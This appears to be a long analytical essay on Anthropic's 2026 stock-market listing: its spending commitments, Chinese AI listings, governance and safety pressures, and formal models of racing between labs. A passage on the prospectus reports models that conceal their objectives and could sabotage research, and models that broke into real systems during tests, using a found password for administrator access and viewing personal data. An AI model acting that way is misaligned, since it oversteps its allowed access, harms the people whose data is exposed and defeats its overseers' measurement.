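Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total, still had $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He called the company profitable on this basis.

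That is a generous reading of the third quarter, when Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations and $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost far more than capacity under long contracts (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's preferred measure, which leaves out the donations and staff pay in shares, showed a profit of $2.5 billion. But paying staff in shares still costs shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

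Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. It then seems to have picked up again. By the end of October the company's run-rate revenue, an estimate of annual sales based on recent ones, was about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About half is due by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The commitments include about $121 billion for Google's cloud. Contracts without a fixed price could add another $150 billion to $175 billion.

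Of the total, $214 billion is in contracts that Anthropic can cancel or that depend on conditions that have yet to be met. Other contracts are "take or pay", meaning that Anthropic must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

Only $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That was enough to pay the first year's bills twice without an IPO.

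The bills then rise sharply, to an average of about $116 billion a year for the remaining $378 billion due by the end of 2030. That is more than Anthropic's current annual sales, and it doesn't include staff costs. The IPO and private sale raised about $118 billion before fees, enough to pay roughly one year of these bills. Anthropic will have to cover the rest through growth, borrowing or more share sales.

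Anthropic says its spending on compute supports research, model development, customers and its own use of Claude. It hopes to replace short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity, including dedicated infrastructure it calls Anthropic Direct.

Much of the borrowing behind Anthropic's compute appears in other companies' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, equal to a fifth of what SpaceX raised in its IPO. Either side can cancel the contract with 90 days' notice.

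### The Chinese listings

Z.ai began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, raising about $560 million at a valuation of about $7 billion. MiniMax listed the next day and raised about $620 million. Anthropic went public ten months after Z.ai, and The Straits Times called it the first major AI lab to do so.

By July, investors valued Z.ai at nearly $65 billion. The increase since its January IPO made its shareholders richer but gave the company no money, because it had sold its shares at the January price. To benefit, Z.ai has to sell new shares. Issuing 5% more at the July valuation would raise about $3.3 billion, nearly six times what its IPO raised. This is probably one reason Z.ai planned a second listing in Shanghai, where it could also reach mainland investors who can't easily buy shares in Hong Kong.

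Moonshot and DeepSeek have moved more slowly. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff at the end of 2025 that the company had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to list. DeepSeek long relied on money from the hedge fund where it began, but by July 2026 it was apparently considering a listing too. *Anthropic eyes autumn IPO to beat OpenAI and DeepSeek to public markets* (Hsiao, 2026) described DeepSeek as a possible entrant to the stock market, along with Anthropic and OpenAI.

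Chinese chipmakers have raised more than the model developers. Moore Threads, which designs graphics processors, raised about $1.1 billion in Shanghai in December 2025. Its competitor MetaX raised about $600 million there two weeks later, and Biren raised about $720 million in Hong Kong in January. The memory maker CXMT planned a Shanghai offering of about $4 billion. Because China is short of chips, especially high-bandwidth memory, money invested in CXMT may eventually help Chinese AI more than the same amount invested in Z.ai.

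### Why Chinese companies raise less

The main reason is that Chinese AI companies have far less revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors will pay a lot for fast growth, but few would invest $80 billion in a company with very small sales.

Since January 2025, the US government has also barred Americans from some private investments in Chinese AI developers and required them to report others. Before then, American venture capital was an important source of money for Chinese technology start-ups.

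Chinese state funds replace part of this. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). China's third state semiconductor fund has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) to invest over many years, which is 40% of the sum Anthropic raised in November.

Stock-exchange rules also give the government influence over who can raise money. The STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's section for technology companies, lets some companies list before they make a profit, and in June 2025 regulators extended its most lenient standard to AI companies. Hong Kong has had special listing rules for young technology companies since 2023. But a mainland company needs clearance from China's securities regulator before it lists in Hong Kong or abroad. Developers whose plans fit the government's priorities, such as using Chinese chips, probably find it easier to get clearance and state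 money.

The gap in total investment is similarly large. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, though this leaves out much of the Chinese state's spending. OpenAI raised more than that American total in one funding round in March 2026. Among large established companies, the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026 is about 37 times Alibaba's planned yearly average.

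### From dollars to gigawatts

The industry measures large data centres by the electricity they use. When OpenAI and its partners planned the Stargate data centres in 2025, they expected to pay $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt including chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a range of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt that year. The table uses $50 billion. At $60 billion, the money from each offering would buy a sixth less capacity.

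| Money raised | Amount | Data-centre capacity | Time the four American companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private round in March | $122 billion | 2.4 gigawatts | 69 days |
| Anthropic, IPO and private sale | $118 billion | 2.4 gigawatts | 66 days |
| SpaceX, IPO | $75 billion | 1.5 gigawatts | 42 days |
| MiniMax, IPO | $0.62 billion | 12 megawatts | 8 hours |
| Z.ai, IPO | $0.56 billion | 11 megawatts | 8 hours |

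The amounts for Anthropic exclude shares sold by existing holders, and the amount for SpaceX excludes any extra shares its underwriters bought. None of these companies will spend all the money on building data centres. Anthropic rents most of its capacity, and its $118 billion would cover nearly eight years of its contract with SpaceX.

The Chinese figures overstate what Z.ai and MiniMax can buy, because they were calculated as if both companies could get the same equipment at the same price. US export controls prevent that, and more money won't help the companies much if they can't buy good chips.

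The American proceeds could lengthen the capability lag by about one or two months. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the 3.9 gigawatts that Anthropic and SpaceX could buy would power about 2.8 million H100s. The United States has about 12 million H100-equivalents, so its total would rise by some 22%. In the earlier formula for the lag, in which compute grows g-fold and shared methods improve h-fold each year, a computing gap 1.22 times as large adds ln 1.22 / (ln g + ln h) years. With the earlier values (g = 3.3 and h = 3), that is 0.087 years, or about one month. Newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, and if they did twice as much, the two offerings would add about two months.

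This is a rough upper estimate, because SpaceX will spend some of its money on rockets and satellites, and both companies would have bought some of this compute without an IPO. The gain is also one-time, so the lead would stay larger only if American developers kept raising money faster than Chinese ones.

### Do listings widen the American lead?

The best argument that they do concerns long-term contracts. Chipmakers and data-centre builders have to invest years ahead, so they prefer customers who can credibly promise to pay. A listed company with a market value above $1 trillion can commit to larger contracts and usually gets better prices. Anthropic's third-quarter loss shows how much it costs to depend on short-term rentals. No independent Chinese developer could sign contracts worth anywhere near $895 billion.

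However, Anthropic had plenty of money in 2026. It had about $131 billion available when it filed its prospectus, but it still had to rent expensive capacity at short notice, which suggests that finished data centres were scarcer than cash. If several rich American companies compete for a fixed supply of chips, much of their extra money raises the price. Listings will probably matter more from 2028, when suppliers will have had time to build more and Anthropic's bills will be larger.

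The opposite argument is that cheap Chinese models could undermine the valuations that all this capital depends on. American developers need high future profits to justify their share prices. If customers can get nearly the same quality for much less, those profits may never arrive, and investors will stop paying for data centres. A similar fear led investors to sell American technology stocks when DeepSeek released R1.

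Anthropic's finances would be vulnerable to a price war. Customers who pay by usage provide 79% of its revenue and can quickly switch to another model, while many of its payments are fixed for years. Lower prices and discounts already reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, to $5.4 billion. Nolan suggested that competitors' price cuts may be responsible, but those competitors include American as well as Chinese companies.

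So far, the damage looks small. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. When Anthropic listed, Kimi K3 had been on sale for four months at a fraction of the price of Anthropic's best models, but investors still paid more than the company had first asked. They had become more cautious, though. Six weeks before the roadshow, Anthropic had been hoping for a valuation close to $2 trillion.

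American politics seems to have worried investors more than Chinese competition that month. On 5 November the Nasdaq had its worst day in 19 months after Democratic gains in the midterm elections raised fears of stricter AI regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Investors also worried about debt, high interest rates and whether companies were building too many data centres.

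Only a very large fall in its share price would stop a company like Anthropic from raising money. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it can pay for a gigawatt of data centres by issuing 3.3% more shares. At $500 billion, it would have to issue 10% more, which is unpleasant for shareholders but possible. The bigger risk is that lenders lose confidence in Anthropic's ability to pay its rent. The companies that borrow to build its data centres could then struggle to finance them, and Broadcom could have to honour its guarantee.

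Such a crash would also affect Chinese developers. Kelvin Wong, an analyst at the trading company OANDA, told Xinhua that a lasting fall in Anthropic's shares could make investors reassess AI companies generally. Z.ai's valuation rose about ninefold in six months, so it could fall quickly too. Chinese companies that charge low prices are also hurt by them, and these companies have much less cash to absorb losses. But Alibaba can pay for AI from its other businesses, and state funds can keep investing when share prices fall. A crash would therefore probably narrow the gap in spending between the two countries, even if it bankrupted some Chinese start-ups.

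## What a stock-market listing does to safety decisions

A listing exposes a company to investors who mostly want fast growth, but they cannot force Anthropic, SpaceX or OpenAI to release a model. Seven founders control most of the votes at Anthropic, Elon Musk controls most of them at SpaceX, and a nonprofit foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI, which has not yet listed. Fixed computing bills and employees who own shares probably put more pressure on safety decisions than shareholders' votes do. Disclosure rules and the threat of lawsuits favour safety, though they encourage companies to be candid about risks more than to be cautious. Nearly all of this is untested, since Anthropic had been public for only sixteen days by 5 December.

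### Where the pressure comes from

Listed American companies report results every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts beforehand. Missing a forecast usually lowers the share price, so managers have a reason to bring revenue forward and postpone costs. Safety work is easy to postpone because its staff and computing time count as expenses immediately, while the harm it prevents doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

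Pressure to meet quarterly forecasts mainly affects decisions about releasing finished models. Holding back a finished model loses sales immediately, while delaying the start of training loses none until the model would have been ready, months later. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew by $10 billion in October. If a six-week hold stopped that growth entirely, run-rate revenue would be $15 billion lower than otherwise, or about $3.8 billion a quarter. The real loss would be smaller, because existing models would keep winning customers. But even one-fourth of that $3.8 billion could cause a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion to miss a forecast it would otherwise have met.

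The people who make safety decisions also have a personal stake in the share price. Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million shares, worth $20 billion at the IPO price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. A 10% fall would cost a founder $2 billion on paper, including $400 million on the shares they plan to keep. Employees hold shares too, and a high share price makes it cheaper for the company to hire people and buy other companies. These incentives discourage safety decisions that investors dislike, and encourage safety only to the extent that investors expect an accident to cost them more than a delay.

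Compulsory disclosure modestly encourages safety. A listed company must publish regular reports and promptly tell investors about certain major events, which makes serious failures harder to hide. But the disclosure rules cover what matters to investors, so they might not require a company to report a dangerous near-miss that cost no money. Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else.

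A company that gives false reassurance in its prospectus risks expensive lawsuits, because share buyers can sue over materially misleading statements without proving that it intended to deceive them. If such a statement came to light and Anthropic's shares fell to 20% below the IPO price, claims on the 1.127 billion shares sold could reach about $19 billion. The website The State of AI warned that playing down the risks was particularly dangerous because a serving Anthropic safety researcher had publicly described them in stark terms, which could contradict the company's filing.

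But liability also discourages companies from making firm promises. Shareholders could sue a company that told them it would stop at a defined danger level and then carried on, but they would struggle to sue one that had promised only to balance its goals. A cautious lawyer will therefore recommend long warnings and vague commitments.

Selling shares widely should make a company less dependent on a few large backers, but the gain is limited for Anthropic because its biggest backers are also its suppliers. Amazon and Google own mainly non-voting shares, but Anthropic cannot run Claude without their data centres. Under its spending commitments, it must also pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September, whether or not it has a new model to sell.

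Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that missing some payments could trigger defaults on other contracts. A supplier can also withhold capacity, whereas an investor who dislikes a delay can only sell shares.

### Who can overrule shareholders

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains what each one does.

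| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
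| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

If a safety delay cost Anthropic several billion dollars, public shareholders who objected could sell their shares or complain, but they could not replace the board. The company's filing says they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shares, so public shareholders could decide the result. A costly safety delay might cause such a disagreement. The Class F share also disappears if the number of founders in their joint company, originally seven, stays below three for 90 days.

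The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect Anthropic's mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. A global-health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist hold four of the five seats, and the fifth is vacant. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) found that the filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust therefore cannot order a delay and can only appoint directors who might insist on one, which takes time.

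The trust's board majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board. Its directors therefore held half of the occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. According to Mowshowitz, who considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, founders and employees together can overrule it.

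Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors a good defence if they delay a model and nearly as good a defence if they release it, because courts seldom second-guess an informed balancing decision.

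Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, but listing has made that much easier. Delaware law requires the plaintiffs to own 2% of a private company, which for Anthropic meant shares worth well over $10 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, so a charity or a wealthy critic could now bring a case.

#### SpaceX

Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes through shares with extra voting rights. He could order a long safety delay and keep his job however much money it cost, or refuse a delay that every other shareholder wanted. SpaceX has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. Safety decisions at SpaceX depend on Musk's judgement alone, and since the listing outsiders have not seen him choose between a model's safety and a large amount of revenue.

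#### OpenAI

OpenAI's foundation has the strongest powers on paper. It owned about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, but it appoints all the directors and can remove them. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

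These powers have not yet been seriously tested. The company held back a model in September, but Altman presented the decision as the company's own, so it did not show whether the foundation could overrule management. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which makes open conflict between the two less likely.

OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety, and reversed its decision after nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Employees were waiting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so many had a financial reason to support Altman as well as loyalty to him. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not run OpenAI without its staff.

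Mission boards sometimes resist financial pressure. Unilever owned the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's but had agreed to give it an independent board. The board's political positions led several US states to withdraw almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, which could not easily remove the board's members. But Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, whereas a delayed frontier model would affect most of Anthropic's or OpenAI's business and the savings of the company's employees.

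Investors seem willing to buy shares with little voting power. According to figures Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This doesn't prove that weak shareholder rights improve results, because founders of promising companies can demand better terms.

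### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains 69,800 words of risk warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Long warnings are partly legal protection, but some of Anthropic's are unusually specific. Anthropic said its models write much of its code and carry out a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage that work. It also warned that models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

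Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

In its prospectus, Anthropic commits to balancing its mission with profit, without promising to put the mission first, and warns that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). But it also says that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement"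 safeguards.

Mowshowitz found the filing too reassuring. He wrote that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down its willingness to pay for safety and treated pacing as something the whole industry should do together. Anthropic delayed its own training a month later without waiting for its rivals, which weakens his last point somewhat. Even so, a company that wants to be free to make expensive safety decisions would do better to warn investors about them plainly.

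In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for shares in a public benefit corporation. Even if they did, Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had first proposed.

### The open letter and the lawsuit

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, led the publication of an open letter titled *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The letter concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

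More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Some signatories have competing commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company. Even so, the range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the letter as a rival's campaign.

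Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, made a more demanding argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). AI companies' leaders say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares replied that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary.

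The letter is poor evidence about the effects of being listed, because every broken pledge it cites dates from when Anthropic was private. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the policy required a pause in training if a model's abilities advanced faster than the necessary safeguards. Anthropic weakened its pledges while it was still private, though the prospect of a listing may have influenced it in its last private months.

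On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. It therefore creates a conflict with securities law, because a company that warns investors fully about catastrophe may give its opponents evidence, but may mislead its shareholders if it says less.

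Amodei answered some of the criticism on 30 November. He defended the idea of a "race to the top", in which a safety-focused company at the frontier raises standards for everyone, and said that stopping AI development entirely was neither realistic nor desirable. But he agreed that the field needed to slow down, and called for legal limits on using AI to build more capable AI. This answers Soares's demand better than the charge of weakened pledges.

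### Evidence from other industries

Comparing listed companies with private ones can mislead, because companies choose when to list. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore compares American firms that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Firms withdraw more often if the Nasdaq falls in the two months after they file, and such a fall has little to do with the quality of their research. Bernstein used this chance variation to estimate that going public reduced the quality of firms' own innovations by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited theirs. The number of patents did not change significantly. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed became less productive, and the firms bought more innovation from outside.

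Patents are a poor measure of safety, but a listing will probably lead to departures at AI companies too, because experienced safety researchers who become rich can afford to leave. If Anthropic's staff face the usual 180-day lock-up, many will first be able to sell their shares freely in mid-May 2027. A listed company can hire replacements, as the firms Bernstein studied did, but new researchers may know less about its models or be less willing to object to a release.

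*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed and private American firms of similar size in the same industries. The private firms invested 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed ones 3.7%. Listed firms also responded less to new investment opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. These findings fit the theory that listed firms give up long-term value to protect their next earnings results. But the two groups may have differed in ways the data did not capture, and most of the private firms were far smaller than any frontier developer.

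Natural gas may be a closer comparison, because drilling, like AI, takes a lot of capital. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) studied 74,670 projects and found that listed firms responded more strongly to new opportunities. Private firms often sold their most expensive projects to listed ones, which could raise money more easily. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, so it is unlikely to underinvest overall. The greater danger is that it will invest heavily in capability and neglect safety, a risk neither study measured.

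The most relevant evidence concerns workplace injuries. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) combined American injury records with analysts' profit forecasts. It focused on firms that met or just beat the forecasts, since they were the most likely to have strained to do so. About one in 24 employees at these firms suffered an injury or illness in a year, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably, a difference of about 12%. Employees at the firms that met or just beat the forecasts also had heavier workloads, and managers had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending.

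The study shows only a correlation, and a busy year could raise both profits and injuries. Still, the mechanism would apply to AI. A developer close to missing a forecast could shorten its tests, overload the people who run them or move computing capacity from safety research to paying customers.

Caskey and Ozel also found that the link was weaker at firms whose insurance premiums rose more with injuries. AI developers may lack this protection, since Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophe. Developers might also cut corners for years before the first disaster, without the frequent injuries that let a factory manager learn quickly that safety cuts went too far.

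### How investors reacted to a safety delay

Eleven days after listing, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors did not panic, but the rise does not show that they reward caution.

The expected cost of the delay was small compared with the normal price movements of a newly listed share. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, the company's value would fall by about 1.1% at a 10% annual discount rate, or about $19 billion at the first day's closing valuation. On that first day alone, the share price fell 13% between the first trade and the close.

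Researchers normally measure such reactions by subtracting the return they would have expected without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Estimating α and β usually takes months of price data. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, so nobody could estimate their expected return reliably.

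Other news also affected the shares. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which may have convinced investors that its technology was further ahead than they had thought. The delay was also not entirely new, because Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus that it put off training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. Amodei's proposals would slow competitors too, so a delay could hurt Anthropic less.

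The reaction counts against the strongest version of the worry about listings, that any safety delay causes a sell-off. It is much weaker evidence about a delay that hurts sales, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models and the postponed one would not have earned anything for months. Holding back a finished model when quarterly revenue was already below forecasts would test investors' patience and the founders' willingness to ignore them.

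## Why competition can reduce safety: the formal models

In formal models, competition makes developers less careful when safety work slows them down and finishing first is worth a lot. Each developer moves faster than they would if they all decided together, which researchers call racing dynamics. The effect grows when an accident at one developer would also ruin its rivals, because each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. But competition can raise safety when the people at risk are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. The models use assumed numbers, so they explain how racing works but don't measure how strong it is in the AI industry.

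### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the simplest model. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, however careful the other teams were.

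A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. The teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = es, so the cut gains it εes/μ. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/2. Neither team can gain by changing its choice alone when the two are equal:

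es/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team gains anything from this risk, because each would still have won half the time if both had chosen complete safety.

The answer changes if the teams can see each other's capabilities. If one team leads by Δ and chooses safety level s, the other must drop to s − Δ to overtake it. This is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. With maximum hostility (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes almost no precautions and causes a disaster 90% of the time. With a lead of 0.5, the risk falls to 50%.

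The table gives the average chance of disaster from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived, with μ = 1.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

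Less hostility between teams lowers the risk of disaster in every case. Adding teams raises it in every case in the table, but can lower it when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

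The most surprising result is that ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know its position in the race can't tell when cutting corners would win it. AI developers are somewhere between the table's columns, since public rankings show whose released models are ahead, but outsiders don't see the unreleased ones.

This is a very simple model. The teams choose once and cannot react to one another, and every precaution slows them down by the same amount.

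### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time and compute. The model follows three equal labs through a "takeoff", the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, and each lab picks one capability research share for the whole period.

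Two forces push the labs to go fast. One is competition for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely, but not certain, to win if it arrives earlier. In the baseline, a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with one-third of the time if all three arrive together.

The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that speeds up therefore bears only a third of the expected loss it causes, and its rivals bear the rest. The model leaves out losses to people outside the labs, so even labs that coordinated perfectly would be less cautious than the public might want.

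Delay has a benefit and a cost. Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability better prepared, but it also spends more months running dangerous systems. Gan measures the total danger as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Labs acting together would accept another month of delay if it reduced H by at least 0.0025, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A racing lab demands a much larger reduction:

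Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

Here N is the number of labs, r the discount rate, κ the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The hazard externality triples the first term, and the contest adds the second. Together, these two effects make a racing lab 33 times as hard to persuade as the labs as a group.

### How far a slowdown delays AI

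Cutting research delays the end of the takeoff by less than one might expect, because compute keeps growing in the meantime. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of research. At a constant share, research capacity therefore doubles every 12 months. If the takeoff lasts 18 months with half of all compute going to research, then with a research share of x per cent it lasts T months, where

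2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The last bracket is 1.83. If the labs halve their research share to 25%, the square root is 1.41, so 2^(T/12) is 3.59 and T is 22.1 months, a delay of only about four months. If compute did not grow and the baseline still took 18 months, the same cut would delay arrival by more than seven months.

Long delays therefore require extreme cuts to capability research. To maximise their joint value, the three labs in Gan's model would devote 0.06% of their compute to it, less than 1/800 of the share they devote when racing, and the takeoff would still be less than four times as long as in the race. The table compares this with other cases, and the lengths marked "about" come from the formula.

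| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab bears all the risk it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| All labs follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
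| One lab follows the rule and two race | 35% for the racers | About 20 months for the racers | 57% |

Removing either the contest or the hazard externality slows the labs sharply, because each strengthens the other. The contest's share of the danger therefore can't be determined exactly. It accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and coordination if it is removed first, but only 39% if the hazard externality is removed first.

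The row with a one-year limit is probably the most useful for policy, because governments might conceivably agree to a year's delay, whereas a near-total halt to capability research for almost six years is hard to imagine. In the model, a one-year delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, but leaves it at almost one in two.

### Rules for one lab, or for only part of the work

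If one lab alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about 27% of the reduction achieved by binding all three labs. But if the prize is less than three times the rest of a lab's value, the other two labs speed up when one slows slightly.

A compulsory safety share has a similar weakness. If every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs raise their research share to 75% and finish about two months sooner. Adding a common limit on research would reduce the risk to 4.1%. The White House accord, which covers audits but not speed, would leave the labs' reasons for racing in place.

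Gan probably overstates how far labs would offset a safety requirement. In the model, labs take the extra research compute from customers, who end up with none. This does not lower the labs' payoffs, which leave out income from customers during the takeoff. Anthropic could not cut off its customers this way, because it has $895 billion of spending commitments to meet. A real lab would have to choose between research and revenue, so a safety requirement should slow it more than it does in the model.

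### Where the numbers come from

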